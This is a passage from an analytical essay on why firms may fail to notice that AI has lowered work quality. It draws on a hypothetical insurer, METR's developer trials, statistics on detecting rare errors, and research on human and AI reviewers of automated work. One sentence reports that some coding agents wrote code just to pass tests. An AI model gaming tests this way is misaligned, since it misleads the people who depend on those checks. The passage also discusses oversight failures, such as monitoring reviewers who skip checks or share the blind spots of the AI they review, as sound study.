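The second trial had 57 developers, ten of whom had been in the first, and more than 800 tasks. The ten returning developers took 18 percent less time on tasks with AI, with a confidence interval from 38 percent less to 9 percent more. The 47 new developers took 4 percent less time, with an interval from 15 percent less to 9 percent more. METR thinks it likely that AI was speeding developers up more by early 2026 than a year earlier, but calls its data very weak evidence of the size of the speedup.

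The main problem was that many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and METR's pay cut from $150 to $50 an hour probably also discouraged participation. Between 30 and 50 percent of participants said they kept some tasks out of the trial because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and twenty without it. Another finished none of the tasks on which METR had forbidden AI. Developers who ran several AI agents at once also found it hard to say how long any one task had taken.

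Holding back one task can change the measured saving a lot. Suppose a developer has five tasks that take 10 hours each by hand and 9 with AI, and a sixth that takes 20 hours by hand and 2 with AI. On all six, AI cuts the total from 70 hours to 47, a saving of 33 percent. If the developer submits only the first five, METR measures a saving of 10 percent. This is why METR thinks its estimates are probably too low.

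The developers' enthusiasm in 2026 was therefore probably at least partly justified. But developers were also positive in early 2025, when AI was slowing them down. They wrongly reported a 20 percent gain then, close to the 18 percent that METR later measured for returning developers. Someone who had only the developers' opinions could not have known that the first gain was illusory and the second was probably real.

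METR measured how long the work took but did not grade its quality. Some developers said that the quality of their finished code, the amount of documentation, or the number of tests differed when they used AI. An employer could know how many hours AI saves without knowing whether the software is getting worse.

### When executives and staff disagree

People's beliefs about their firm also depend on their rank. Starbuck and Mezias describe a 1976 review by Roy Payne and Derek Pugh, covering scores of studies in which people described the structure and culture of their own firms. Members of the same firm disagreed so strongly that an average of their answers was meaningless. Their answers were only weakly related to measurable facts, except on the size of the firm. People of higher status generally viewed their firm more favourably.

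The insurer's directors and its five reviewers may well disagree about the AI for the same reasons. Suppose the directors think it saves each reviewer a day a week, while the reviewers think it saves them an hour. The directors may be relying on the vendor's presentation, or on how well a chatbot drafts their own emails. The reviewers mostly remember the files the AI got wrong, and they have good reason not to mention spare time to an employer that has just dismissed 55 of their colleagues.

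The reviewers are closer to the work than the directors, but they could still be wrong. The developers in METR's 2025 study were doing the work themselves, and they were wrong about how AI affected it. The directors can safely infer from the disagreement only that at least one group is mistaken and that it might be worth paying to find out which. If a reviewer brings them three files in which the AI ignored a photograph, that is more useful than an opinion because they can check the files themselves, although three files can't show how often it happens.

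A rough calculation illustrates how much an investor can learn from a director's opinion. Suppose that quality has fallen at half of the firms that use AI, and that directors say "quality has held up" at 80 percent of the firms where it has and at 60 percent of the firms where it has fallen. Hearing a director say this should then raise an investor's estimate of the chance that quality has held up from 50 percent to 57 percent. If the director instead says that the work has got worse, the chance that it has rises from 50 percent to 67 percent. That is a better reason to order an audit than to scrap the system, since one in three such complaints would be about an AI whose work had not got worse.

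## Why a fall in quality can stay hidden in the data

The critics' third premise is that managers can't see a moderate fall in quality in their own data. Even if the insurer's directors listen to their reviewers and order an audit, honest and capable auditors may not find an answer. Sometimes the sample is too small. In other cases, the firm learns of the mistakes late or never, or someone else fixes them first.

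### Rare errors

Suppose half of the old handlers' wrong decisions were serious, costing the family or the firm more than $10,000. These serious errors made up 2 percent of all claims, or 1,000 a year. If the share rises to 3 percent with the AI, how many files would an auditor have to recheck to detect the change?

*Statistical primer*, a guide to sample sizes for medical researchers, gives a standard formula for comparing two proportions. If p₁ is the old rate, p₂ the new one and p̄ the average of the two, the auditor needs this many files from each period:

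n = [1.960 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.842 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.960 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5 percent, and the 0.842 sets the statistical power at 80 percent. For rates of 2 and 3 percent, the numerator is 0.383 and the denominator is 0.0001, so n is about 3,800. The auditor needs that many old files and the same number of new ones. At two hours a file, reviewing them would take eight people a year, and the insurer has five reviewers. The AI reviewer, at 50 cents a file, could reread them for less than $4,000, but its own mistakes would make the count less accurate.

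The formula divides by the square of the change, so small changes take far more files to detect. A jump from 2 to 10 percent would show up with about 140 files from each period. A rise from 0.2 to 0.3 percent would take about 39,000 from each, or most of a year's claims.

Managers can act on weaker evidence than a researcher would need. With 1,000 files from each period, the new batch would contain more serious errors than the old one about nine times in ten if the rate had risen to 3 percent, but also nearly half the time if nothing had changed. A higher count in the new batch therefore justifies a larger audit, but it won't convince the vendor. Managers can suspect a decline for a long time without being able to demonstrate it.

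An audit that finds no errors is also weaker evidence than it looks. If the true error rate is p, the chance of finding no errors in n files is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5 percent when p is about 3/n. This is the "rule of three", which drug safety specialists use for side effects that never appeared in a trial, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains. An auditor who finds no serious errors in 100 files therefore can't rule out a rate of 3 percent, the rate the directors are worried about. Even after 500 files without a serious error, the rate could still be 0.6 percent, or 300 serious errors a year.

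### Results that depend mostly on luck

Instead of rechecking decisions, the directors could watch results such as how much the firm pays out or how many customers renew. But these results depend on many things besides the quality of the decisions, just as a hospital's infection rates depend on both how ill its patients are and how well it is cleaned.

Advertisers have struggled with this for decades. eBay's usual method was biased, which an experiment could fix. But Lewis and Rao (2013), in *On the Near Impossibility of Measuring the Returns to Advertising*, found that even experiments often can't show whether ads pay off. They analysed 25 experiments in which large American retailers and financial firms spent a total of $2.8 million on online ads. The median campaign reached more than a million people.

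A representative campaign for a retailer cost 14 cents per person. With a profit margin of 50 percent, it had to raise sales by 35 cents per person to earn a 25 percent return. Customers spent $7 on average during the campaign, but the standard deviation was $75, because people bought rarely but spent a lot when they did. An experiment with two million people, half of them shown the ad, would have about a 95 percent chance of detecting that such a campaign had any effect. With 200,000 people, it would miss the effect about three times in four.

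Finding out whether an ad was worth its price is harder still. Only three of the 25 experiments could reliably distinguish a return of 50 percent from a return of zero. The median retail experiment would have had to be 61 times larger to distinguish 10 percent from zero. Lewis and Rao also found that otherwise similar firms in the same industry spent vastly different amounts on advertising, as one would expect if none of them gets clear feedback. They caution that their results may not hold for small firms or new products.

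Payouts are noisy in much the same way. Say the insurer pays $10,000 per claim on average, with a standard deviation of $30,000, and the AI overpays by 1 percent. That is $100 a claim and $5 million a year. For averages, the primer's formula is

n = 2σ²(1.960 + 0.842)² / d²

where σ is the standard deviation and d is the change. It gives about 1.4 million claims before and as many after, which would take the insurer 28 years each way. An audit of files does far better here. A reviewer who reopens a file can see that the firm paid $100 too much for a window, and doesn't have to find the $100 among the differences between broken windows and burnt kitchens.

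### Bills that come later

The insurer saves money on salaries from the first month, but the costs of bad decisions come later. A family harmed by one has to find a lawyer, or wait until its policy comes up for renewal and then leave.

Imagine that the AI saves $3.4 million a year after the vendor's fee, and that the 500 extra serious errors a year eventually cost the firm $12,000 each in settlements, legal fees and lost customers. That makes $6 million for each year's errors, so the change loses money. But if 5 percent of the cost arrives in the year of the mistake, 35 percent in the next year and 60 percent in the year after that, the accounts look like this, in millions of dollars:

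| Year | Saving | Cost of errors arriving that year | Result | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.4 | 0.3 | +3.1 | +3.1 |
| 2 | 3.4 | 2.4 | +1.0 | +4.1 |
| 3 | 3.4 | 6.0 | −2.6 | +1.5 |
| 4 | 3.4 | 6.0 | −2.6 | −1.1 |

For two years the project appears successful, and by then the manager who bought the system may have collected two bonuses and moved to another job. If the directors stop the project at the end of the third year, the firm still faces $9.3 million in bills for mistakes the AI has already made. Insurers set money aside for claims they expect to pay, but this doesn't help much here because the firm believes it was right to refuse these claims.

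### Refusals that nobody checks

Some mistakes never show up in the data. When a judge refuses bail, for example, no one finds out whether the defendant would have come back to court, because that outcome is observed only for defendants who are released. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017) uses this example to show why it is hard to compare a machine's decisions with a person's when earlier human decisions determine which outcomes are recorded. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) describes the same difficulty for AI systems now entering medicine, finance and criminal justice.

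Lenders see whether approved applicants repay their loans, but not whether the applicants they refused would have repaid. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) cites research finding that testing a credit algorithm only on approved applicants misrepresents its accuracy for all applicants. Retraining the algorithm on the same data can make it worse. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) proves that, in the worst case, a single round of training on accepted cases alone produces a model as far from the right one as the range of possible models allows.

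Occasionally an outsider's intervention reveals the missing outcomes. *Belief in the unstructured interview* (Dana, Dawes and Peterson, 2013) describes a case from 1979, when the Texas legislature made a medical school in Houston admit 50 more applicants. The school had first rejected them, largely because of impressions from interviews. Researchers who later followed these students found that they did about as well as the others. Without the order, the school would have gone on seeing outcomes only for the applicants it had picked, most of whom became good doctors.

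The hypothetical insurer would miss a fall in quality in the same way. It pays 40,000 claims a year and refuses 10,000. Under the old handlers, 600 of the payments and 1,400 of the refusals were wrong. Under the AI, wrong payments stay at 600 and wrong refusals rise to 2,400. The firm's accountants check only the payments, because they are looking for money that should not have been paid out, and they find that 98.5 percent were right in both years. But the share of refusals that were right has dropped from 86 to 76 percent. The accountants would also miss an improvement if the AI halved the number of wrong refusals.

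Appeals are supposed to fill this gap, but few people appeal. For plans sold on the US federal health insurance marketplace, insurers denied about 85 million in-network claims in 2024, and patients appealed at least 262,982 of these denials, or about 0.3 percent, according to *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026) by the health policy organisation KFF. Insurers upheld 66 percent of the appealed denials.

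People with strong cases may be more likely to appeal, and a quarter of the stated reasons for denial were administrative, such as a duplicate claim or missing information, so the figures don't show that a third of all denials were wrong. They do show how little an insurer learns about its refusals from the people it refuses. If one in a hundred of the home insurer's refused families appealed, and wrongly refused families were no more likely to appeal than the rest, wrongly refusing a thousand more families a year would raise successful appeals only from 14 to 24.

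### Figures that change their meaning

Appeals could be falling because the AI decides claims better, or because people have given up or never knew they could appeal. In KFF's 2023 survey, only 40 percent of consumers believed they had a legal right to take a denied health claim to a government agency or an independent medical expert.

Phone call numbers are just as ambiguous, and they were at issue in a dispute over job cuts at the Commonwealth Bank of Australia in 2025. Suppose 1,000 of the home insurer's customers call with a problem each month, and its staff solve 900 of those problems. The firm then has a chatbot handle callers first. The chatbot solves 200 problems, another 200 callers give up in frustration, and 600 reach the staff, who solve 540. Calls to staff have fallen by 40 percent, and the staff still solve nine in ten, but the firm now solves 740 problems a month instead of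 900. A manager who had spent years treating call volume as a sign of trouble would think things were improving.

Faster work can similarly hide a fall in quality. Oliva and Sterman (2001), in *Cutting corners and working overtime*, hypothesised that the intangible, labour-intensive nature of services combines with ordinary management practices to push firms, and sometimes whole industries, towards giving customers less service. This could start at the insurer if its overloaded reviewers began to spend 20 minutes on a file instead of 30. The monthly report would show productivity up by half, and the directors would use the 20-minute figure to plan next year's staffing. A reviewer who still took 30 minutes would then look slow.

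AI has also given managers new metrics that they don't yet know how to interpret. Some companies judge their engineers by how many tokens they use, the small pieces of text by which AI companies bill. In *The AI Era's Lines of Code?*, Agarwal, Lvova and colleagues (2026) tracked 404 engineers at the software company JetBrains for five weeks and compared their token use with their commits, the batches of code changes they saved. Among weeks with similar numbers of commits, token use at the 90th percentile was 39 to 240 times that at the 10th. When an engineer used twice as many tokens as usual, they made only about 10 percent more commits.

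Engineers also used about 45 percent more tokens for the same number of commits in weeks when they worked with a newly released AI model. A manager tracking tokens per commit would have seen efficiency fall sharply when the model came out, although the engineers were producing as much as before. Commits are also only a proxy metric, since they don't measure the quality of the code.

### Repairs in someone else's budget

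If colleagues repair the AI's mistakes before the customer notices, quality doesn't fall, but the saving is smaller than it looks. The insurer's AI might write confusing letters, so that one claimant in five goes to a branch and a clerk spends half an hour explaining the decision. That comes to 5,000 hours a year, or nearly three full-time jobs. The claims department's budget shows 55 fewer salaries, but the branches' budget doesn't show the extra work, because the branches employ the same clerks as before and nobody records why a customer came in.

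*Queue & AI* (2026), a mathematical model of work passing through review, leads to the same conclusion for whole economies: productivity statistics overstate the gains from AI if they count the time saved on each task but leave out the rework other people have to do.

The best-known attempt to measure this is a 2025 survey on "workslop", AI-generated work that looks finished but does little to advance the task (Niederhoffer, Kellerman and colleagues, 2025, *AI-Generated “Workslop” Is Destroying Productivity*). Researchers at the coaching company BetterUp and Stanford's Social Media Lab questioned 1,150 full-time American desk workers online in August and September. Forty percent said they had received workslop in the past month. On average, they estimated that workslop made up 15.4 percent of the work they received and that each incident took up nearly two hours of their time. BetterUp's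 *The hidden cost of workslop* estimates the cost at $186 a month for each affected employee, or $9 million a year for an organisation of 10,000 people.

These numbers are much less reliable than they look. Nobody inspected the work, and respondents judged for themselves whether a colleague had used AI, whether the result was poor and how long it had held them up. Built In, a technology news site, notes that the cost estimate also relies on the salaries they reported. In *Is there an AI workslop problem?*, Collins (2025) makes the more serious objection that the survey had nothing to compare the answers with. It didn't ask about bad work colleagues had produced without AI, or about good work they had produced with it. Somebody who sends a thin AI-written report today may well have sent equally thin reports before using AI.

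BetterUp also sells the coaching it recommends as a remedy. BetterUp's *Workslop* reports that in a later survey, 84 percent of leaders said AI saved them time, 6.5 hours a week on average, though this figure is also self-reported. The original survey is reasonable evidence that many people believe they are fixing a colleague's AI-generated work, but it can't support the claim in the article's title.

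In JetBrains' survey of its staff, 55 percent of the 299 people who answered the question had dealt with material from colleagues that they suspected was AI-generated, and they spent an average of 1.6 hours a week on it. In most of their evaluations of coding agents, technical staff reported that the tool had saved them time, with a median of 10 hours that week. Those answers covered only the person's own use of the tool, so a manager who added up the savings would have missed the 1.6 hours. These hours are again the workers' own estimates, and JetBrains builds AI coding tools.

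Employees do notice the extra work, even if no report records it. In *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?* (2026), 187 respondents, or 18.9 percent, complained that AI shifts work to the person who receives its output. Managers may notice it more than anyone. BetterUp found that 54 percent of them had received workslop, against 38.5 percent of staff without managerial duties, and at JetBrains team leads handled suspected AI material more often than others did. *Shopify CEO Warns AI 'Slop Grenades' Shift Work To Coworkers* (Southern, 2026) reports that Shopify's chief executive, Tobi Lütke, has publicly warned about unreviewed AI output being passed to coworkers. Shifting work to recipients therefore hides the amount of extra work better than its existence, at least in offices where managers read the same documents as everyone else.

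### Several changes at once

Even if the insurer counted every wrong decision, the count could mislead it. In the month the AI starts work, the firm also launches a phone app that makes small claims easier to file. Simple claims rise from 75 to 90 percent of all claims.

| | Old handlers | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Simple claims | 2% wrong (75% of claims) | 3% wrong (90% of claims) |
| Complicated claims | 10% wrong (25% of claims) | 13% wrong (10% of claims) |
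| All claims | 4% wrong | 4% wrong |

The AI has become worse at both kinds of claim, but the overall error rate hasn't changed. The directors can discover this by comparing earlier and current error rates for each kind separately, if somebody recorded which claims were simple. They can't do the same for changes that nobody recorded.

A comparison group makes it much easier to tell how much of a change the AI caused. If complaints per 1,000 claims go from 20 to 27 in branches that use the AI, and from 20 to 25 in similar branches that don't, the AI probably accounts for two of the extra seven and something else, such as a bad winter, for the other five. A firm that switched every branch on the same day has only the first pair of numbers, so it can't tell whether the AI caused the whole increase, as critics might claim, or the winter did, as the vendor might.

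The AI may also change during the comparison. A new model came out in the fourth week of the JetBrains study and accounted for 45 percent of all token spending within two weeks. The researchers knew which model each call used, so they could examine the new model's effect separately. The insurer couldn't do this unless its vendor disclosed the change.

Small differences between groups distort a comparison most when the effect being measured is also small. In one of Lewis and Rao's examples, an ad breaks even if it persuades one viewer in 6,000 to buy. If the people who saw it were already ten percentage points more likely to buy, that difference would be 600 times as large as the ad's effect. Moderate declines in quality are far larger than one in 6,000, so the insurer has an easier measurement problem than the advertiser.

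### Errors that show up quickly

All of these mechanisms weaken as errors become more frequent and more expensive. One retailer that Lewis and Rao studied spent 11 cents per person on its first campaign and 39 cents on its second. The standard error of its estimated return fell from 57 percentage points to 15, because a bigger effect is easier to detect against the same noise.

Mistakes are also easier to detect when the person harmed knows about them at once and can tell where they came from. Suppose the insurer's AI starts sending one payment in ten to the wrong bank account. The firm makes about 160 payments on a working day, so each day about 16 families don't receive money they were expecting, and they phone the firm. They know how much they were owed and when it was due. The bank's records show which account got the money and which system sent it, and no clerk can hide the loss by covering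 it from a branch's budget. The directors would probably hear of the problem within a week, without any statistical sampling. But the same AI could refuse valid claims for worn roofs for years without the directors finding out.

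## Whether people who check automated work catch its errors

Besides relying on complaints, the insurer kept five of its sixty handlers to review the AI's decisions. A good reviewer could catch a wrong refusal that the family never appeals. The critics' fourth premise is that such reviewers don't catch enough errors, either because they can't or because they have too little incentive to check carefully.

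### Watching a machine that is usually right

In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) wrote about industrial plants and aircraft in which computers were taking over from human operators. Designers thought the operators were unreliable and automated whatever they could. This left the operators to watch the computer and do the tasks nobody knew how to automate.

People are bad at watching automated work for errors. Experiments on vigilance have shown that even highly motivated people can't keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour when little happens on it. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Bainbridge also argued that if a firm installs a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, even an attentive operator has no sound basis for overruling it.

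The insurer's reviewers are better placed to catch errors than a plant operator. They read files at their own pace, and they may well be better than the AI at judging a photograph of a roof. But most of the decisions they check are correct. If 6 percent of the AI's decisions are wrong, a perfect reviewer would find about one error in every 17 files. At half an hour a file, the five reviewers can check about 19,000 of the year's 50,000 claims.

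*Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes errors of commission, such as accepting the AI's refusal although the photographs contradict it, from errors of omission, such as overlooking water damage because the AI didn't mention it. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), the psychologists Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey's review of experiments, found that both experts and novices grow complacent about automation when other tasks compete for their attention. The reviewers' years as handlers therefore won't fully protect them, especially if they also have to answer the phone.

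The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with suggestions they believed came from an AI. Some of the suggestions were wrong. Participants corrected fewer of these errors when doing so took extra work, and those who viewed AI favourably also corrected fewer.

Confidence is not a reliable sign that a check has worked. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study in which 36 people supervised an AI that wrote software. They ran generic checks that were unlikely to expose defects that caused no visible failure, so they missed these defects but still felt confident.

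The same paper compares two AI systems whose accuracy, working alone, differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76 percent reliability, people had to review 39.2 percent of one system's work and 29.6 percent of the other's, a difference that a vendor's accuracy figure wouldn't reveal. On the insurer's 50,000 claims, it would mean reviewing 4,800 more files, which is more than a year's work for one reviewer.

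### Why rare errors get through

People miss rare errors partly because they get bored, but skipping a check can also be a reasonable response to a wrong belief. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested this with AI models as the reviewers, which rules out boredom. Each reviewer received a draft brief and could look up its figures. Thirty percent of the drafts contained a wrong figure, which would take 600 minutes to correct if it reached the client.

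When the reviewers knew the true error rate, all 40 looked something up and no wrong figure reached the client. When the researchers told them that only 3 percent of drafts had an error, 29 of 40 looked nothing up, and 22.5 percent of the briefs went out with a wrong figure. The misinformed reviewers saved 21 minutes of checking per draft but caused an average of 135 minutes of later work.

If the 3 percent figure had been true, accepting a draft unchecked would have lost 18 minutes on average and saved 21, so the reviewers did roughly what their information justified. Across the whole experiment, every reviewer that looked up a line exposing the error corrected it, and all 16 errors that got through went to reviewers that never looked at such a line. The insurer's reviewers could come to make the same mistake without anyone misinforming them. If they know only about the errors they catch,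 each error they miss makes the AI look more reliable.

### An experiment with 1,261 managers

Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, asked whether people check a document differently depending on who they think wrote it. They surveyed 1,261 managers in finance and human resources, 23 percent of whom said their firm listed AI agents on its organisation chart or a similar chart of who does which work.

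About a week later, 857 of the managers came back for the experiment, and 813 of them passed an attention check. Each had 20 minutes to find the errors that the researchers had put into five documents, which were budgets for the finance managers and job descriptions for the others. A third of the managers read that they had drafted the documents with an AI tool. Another third read that the author was ALEX-3, an AI employee who reported to them, and the rest read that it was Alex, a human employee. The documents were the same whichever of these descriptions they read.

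The researchers scored the 713 managers who submitted a review on a scale from 0 to 100 that combines the share of errors a manager caught with the share of the manager's flags that were right. They also asked each manager whether they wanted somebody else to review the documents. Almost everyone did when it was free, so the researchers asked again with raffle-style tickets at stake. Managers who requested a second review won tickets if they had caught fewer than half of the errors and lost tickets if they had caught more than half.

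| Managers | Score with "AI tool" label | Change with "AI employee" label | Wanted second review with "AI tool" label | Change with "AI employee" label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 48 | 0 | 46% | +3 points |
| Firm has no AI on its chart | 49 | +2 | 45% | −3 points |
| Firm has AI on its chart | 44 | −7 | 50% | +22 points |

Across all managers, the labels had no statistically significant effect on any of the main results. Among managers whose firms had AI on the chart, calling the author an AI employee lowered the score by 7 points, or 16 percent, and raised requests for a second review by 22 points, or 44 percent. These managers also assigned about 9 points less of the responsibility for the documents to themselves and about 8 points more to the AI.

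Wiles and colleagues assigned the labels at random, so it is fair to attribute the difference within the subgroup to the label. But the subgroup is small. If its members returned at the same rate as everyone else, only about 55 of them handed in a review under each label. The label's effect on the score differed by 8.4 points between the two kinds of firm, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 1 to 16.

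The researchers also split the managers by daily use of AI, by industry and by size of firm, and found no similar pattern. If none of the four splits had a real effect, chance alone would still produce at least one "significant" difference in scores nearly one time in five. The result for second reviews is stronger, since a gap that large would arise by chance only about one time in 250. Firms that put an AI on the chart are larger and keener on AI, and their managers may differ in other ways, so neither result shows that doing so makes managers careless. The paper is also a preliminary draft, and the finding needs to be replicated with more managers from such firms.

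Most managers caught fewer than half of the errors, which suggests that asking for another review was often the right decision, although Wiles and colleagues interpret the extra requests as a sign of weaker oversight. In the subgroup, the "AI employee" label also made requests correspond more closely to how well managers had done. Asking for another review helps the firm only if the second reviewer reads the document more carefully than the first.

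The more important figure for the insurer is the share of errors managers caught, which hardly depended on the label. Those who thought they were checking an AI tool's work caught about 41 percent, and those who thought a person had written it did no better. The managers had only twenty minutes to check five documents, and people may try harder when the budget is their own. But these managers were experienced and knew that their task was to find mistakes.

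### Missing most errors but noticing a decline

Suppose the insurer's reviewers also catch 41 percent of the errors in the 19,000 files they read. If 6 percent of the AI's decisions are wrong, the reviewers will correct about 470 of the year's 3,000 errors, which is weak protection for policyholders.

The directors could still learn a good deal from the number of corrections. At an error rate of 4 percent, the same reviewers would make about 310 corrections, and a rise from 310 to 470 is too large to be due to chance. So even when checkers miss most errors, their corrections can show that quality has fallen, provided that somebody counts them and the checkers are as careful as before.

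Both conditions can easily fail. The firm has no earlier count, because nobody reviewed the old handlers' decisions in this way. If the reviewers came to trust the AI more and their catch rate fell from 41 percent to 27 percent, they would still make about 310 corrections at the higher error rate, and the directors would see no change. The firm could detect the drop in vigilance by adding known errors to the reviewers' work and counting how many they catch.

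### When skipping the check pays

The reviewers discussed so far were trying to do their job. Three theoretical papers from 2026 analyze what happens when a worker or firm loses more than it gains by checking.

*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who can do a task by hand, give it to an AI, or give it to an AI and check the result. The worker is rational and knows how accurate the AI is. More checking finds more errors, but each further error takes more effort to find. The firm judges the worker only by results and doesn't control how the worker gets them.

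Take a worker who is so poor at spotting the AI's errors that checking isn't worth the effort. Let C be the effort the worker saves by using the AI, and g the amount by which the AI is less accurate than the worker. The worker's stake in a right answer is S₁, meaning the reward for success plus the penalty for failure, and the firm's stake is S₂. The firm bears a fraction ξ of the worker's effort cost, for example through pay. The worker then hands over the task, and the firm is worse off for it, whenever

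S₁g < C < S₂g/ξ.

In the paper's main numerical example, the worker is right 75 percent of the time and the AI 65 percent, so the accuracy gap, g, is 0.1. The stakes are 14 for the worker and 26 for the firm, and ξ is 0.3. The condition holds when C, the worker's cost of doing the task by hand, is between 1.4 and 8.7. If C is 2, using the AI leaves the worker better off by 0.6 and the firm worse off by 2.0.

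A more accurate AI can lower the quality of a firm's work. If the AI's accuracy rises to 70 percent, the lower limit falls from 1.4 to 0.7. A worker with a cost of 1, who used to do the task by hand, now gives it to the AI, and the firm's work is right 70 percent of the time instead of 75. In the basic model the worker switches all at once, so a modest upgrade could change a whole department's habits within weeks. A manager who had just heard about the upgrade would have little reason to expect a decline. The same system can raise quality if the worker is good at finding the AI's mistakes.

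Huang and colleagues illustrate the model with one clinician reading chest X-rays. The clinician was right on 44.7 percent of cases alone and 39.5 percent with the AI's help, a difference of two cases out of 38, and took about a third less time with the AI. The example shows how to fit the model to data but doesn't test the model.

One remedy in the paper is for the firm to pay workers for the checking it can observe, which makes unchecked handovers rarer in the model. But the model assumes that the firm can see real effort. Most firms see something closer to Bainbridge's log, which operators can fill in without noticing what they write. If the insurer paid its reviewers for each file they opened, the multitask incentive problem would return, because reviewers would earn more by opening files quickly than by checking them carefully.

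Fahn, Li and Sun (2026), in *Toward a Bad Job Economy*, look at the firm's side of the bargain. A worker can make a high effort, which always produces good work, or a low effort, which produces it with probability q. The firm sees the result but not the effort, and it can't fine the worker for a bad result. To make high effort worthwhile, it has to pay at least

w = (c₁ − c₂)/(1 − q)

for good work, where c₁ is the worker's cost of high effort and c₂ the cost of low effort. The crucial assumption is that AI lowers c₂ by more than c₁, because it makes a passable draft very easy and a careful one only somewhat easier.

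Suppose good work is worth 100 to the firm, low effort succeeds 80 percent of the time, and the worker could get a benefit of 5 elsewhere. AI reduces the cost of high effort from 10 to 9 and of low effort from 6 to 3.

| | Pay that secures high effort | Firm's profit with high effort | Firm's profit with low effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 20 | 80 | 69 |
| After AI | 30 | 70 | 72 |

Before AI, the firm pays for high effort and earns 80. With AI, careful work is easier to do but more expensive to reward, so the firm settles for low effort and earns 72. One piece of work in five now fails, and the worker's net benefit falls from 10 to 5. Both the firm and the worker would have preferred not to have the AI, but the firm may be unable to keep it out if employees can use a chatbot secretly.

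This firm's managers expect the failures and have decided that preventing them costs too much, so they are among the managers who knew about poor performance and accepted it. The model also assumes that they can see which work is bad, which the insurer often can't.

The result depends on the assumption about effort. An AI that put the relevant policy clause and photograph beside every decision might save more effort in a careful review than in a careless one. Employers would then need to pay less to motivate careful reviews. Fahn and colleagues support their assumption with studies in which AI helped weaker workers most in writing and customer support, but those studies provide little evidence about tools built for checking.

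### The measurability gap

In the model of Catalini and colleagues, the cost of automating a task is its complexity divided by the product of computing power and available knowledge. It falls as computers and data improve. The cost of verifying the result is

expert's wage × time until the truth comes out ÷ expert's experience.

Experienced people check work faster but cost more. If doubling an expert's experience halves the time a check takes and nearly triples the expert's wage, each check costs about 40 percent more.

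The measurability gap is the share of tasks that AI can do more cheaply than people, minus the share whose results people can afford to check. If AI is cheaper on 70 tasks in a hundred and the firm can afford to check 40, the gap is 30, which is the smallest possible number of unchecked automated tasks. If only 20 of those 40 are among the 70, the firm will have 50 unchecked automated tasks. Catalini and colleagues expect the gap to widen, because computing power grows quickly and people's time doesn't.

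How much a firm spends on checking also depends on what its mistakes cost it. An insurer that expects courts to punish wrong refusals will budget more for checking than one that expects nobody to sue. The model therefore applies to firms that choose not to check as well as firms that can't.

The formula counts work as harder to check when the results take longer to arrive, which overstates the difficulty for some work. A court may take 18 months to overturn an insurer's refusal, but the insurer can pay a surveyor to inspect the roof next week. Catalini and colleagues include better measurement of this kind among their remedies.

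### Whether people limit how much a firm can check

Human attention is limited, but the insurer has only five reviewers because it dismissed 55 handlers, and it could pay for more checking with part of the money it saved. The stronger claim is that machines can't do the checking in people's place.

Programs already do much of the checking in mathematics. When someone writes a proof in a formal language, a program can check every step, however long the proof is and whether a person or an AI wrote it. People still have to make sure that the theorem is the one they meant to prove. Programmers use automated tests, which run code and compare the result with the right answer. A test covers only the cases that somebody thought of, and Vaid's agents sometimes wrote code just to pass a test.

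Catalini and colleagues accept that some work, such as proofs, is much easier to check than to do. But they classify any check a machine can carry out, such as a software test, as execution, not verification. Under this definition, verification always depends on people, because a check stops counting as verification once machines learn to do it. The useful question for a firm is how much of its work only people can check.

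At the insurer, a program could check whether the policy was in force on the day of the storm and whether somebody subtracted the excess correctly. Judging the photographs would require an AI reviewer, which is cheap enough to run on every file.

Catalini and colleagues warn that an AI reviewer may share the blind spots of the AI it checks. Suppose a reviewer would normally miss one error in five, or 200 out of 1,000 wrong decisions. If half of the errors come from a weakness that both systems share, it would miss all 500 of those and 100 of the rest, leaving 600. The directors might believe that only 200 remained, which is the false confidence that Catalini and colleagues fear. But the managers in the experiment by Wiles and colleagues caught 41 percent of errors, and at that rate they would have left 590.

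By this calculation, even a heavily flawed AI reviewer can match hurried people at a far lower cost. Catalini and colleagues assume that shared errors are a severe problem but don't measure how common they are, which probably varies by model and task. The AI reviewers in *Counting the Bandages* also skipped checks as readily as people did when their estimate of the error rate was low. They were easier to correct, however, and all of them checked the work when given the correct error rate.

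### Where the next reviewers come from

The insurer's five reviewers know what a worn roof looks like because they spent years deciding claims. Bainbridge observed in 1983 that the people monitoring automated plants had likewise been manual operators, and that later generations couldn't be expected to have their skills. Even former operators lose their skills, because people retrieve knowledge less well when they seldom use it.

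Catalini and colleagues call this the missing junior loop. In the simplest version of their model, experience grows with hands-on work and simulated practice and fades at a constant rate. If it fades by 10 percent a year and nobody practises, half is gone in about seven years. A fuller version multiplies practice by formal education, so education cannot make up for a complete lack of practice.

Their equation leaves out what people learn by reviewing. Someone who decides each case from the photographs before seeing the AI's answer is practising much as a handler would, and *Trusting the Tool* cites research in which deciding first also made people less likely to over-rely on the AI. Someone who only reads the AI's reasons and clicks "approve" probably learns much less. Catalini and colleagues point to falling demand for entry-level workers in occupations exposed to AI, which is evidence that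 fewer people are getting the training, but it will take years to find out whether the reviewers of the 2030s are worse.

Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short period each shift. The insurer could do something similar by having people decide one claim in twenty from scratch. At the old pace, those 2,500 claims a year would keep three handlers busy. If the firm chose the claims at random, it would also have a comparison group.

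## Whether customers, competitors and investors expose the decline

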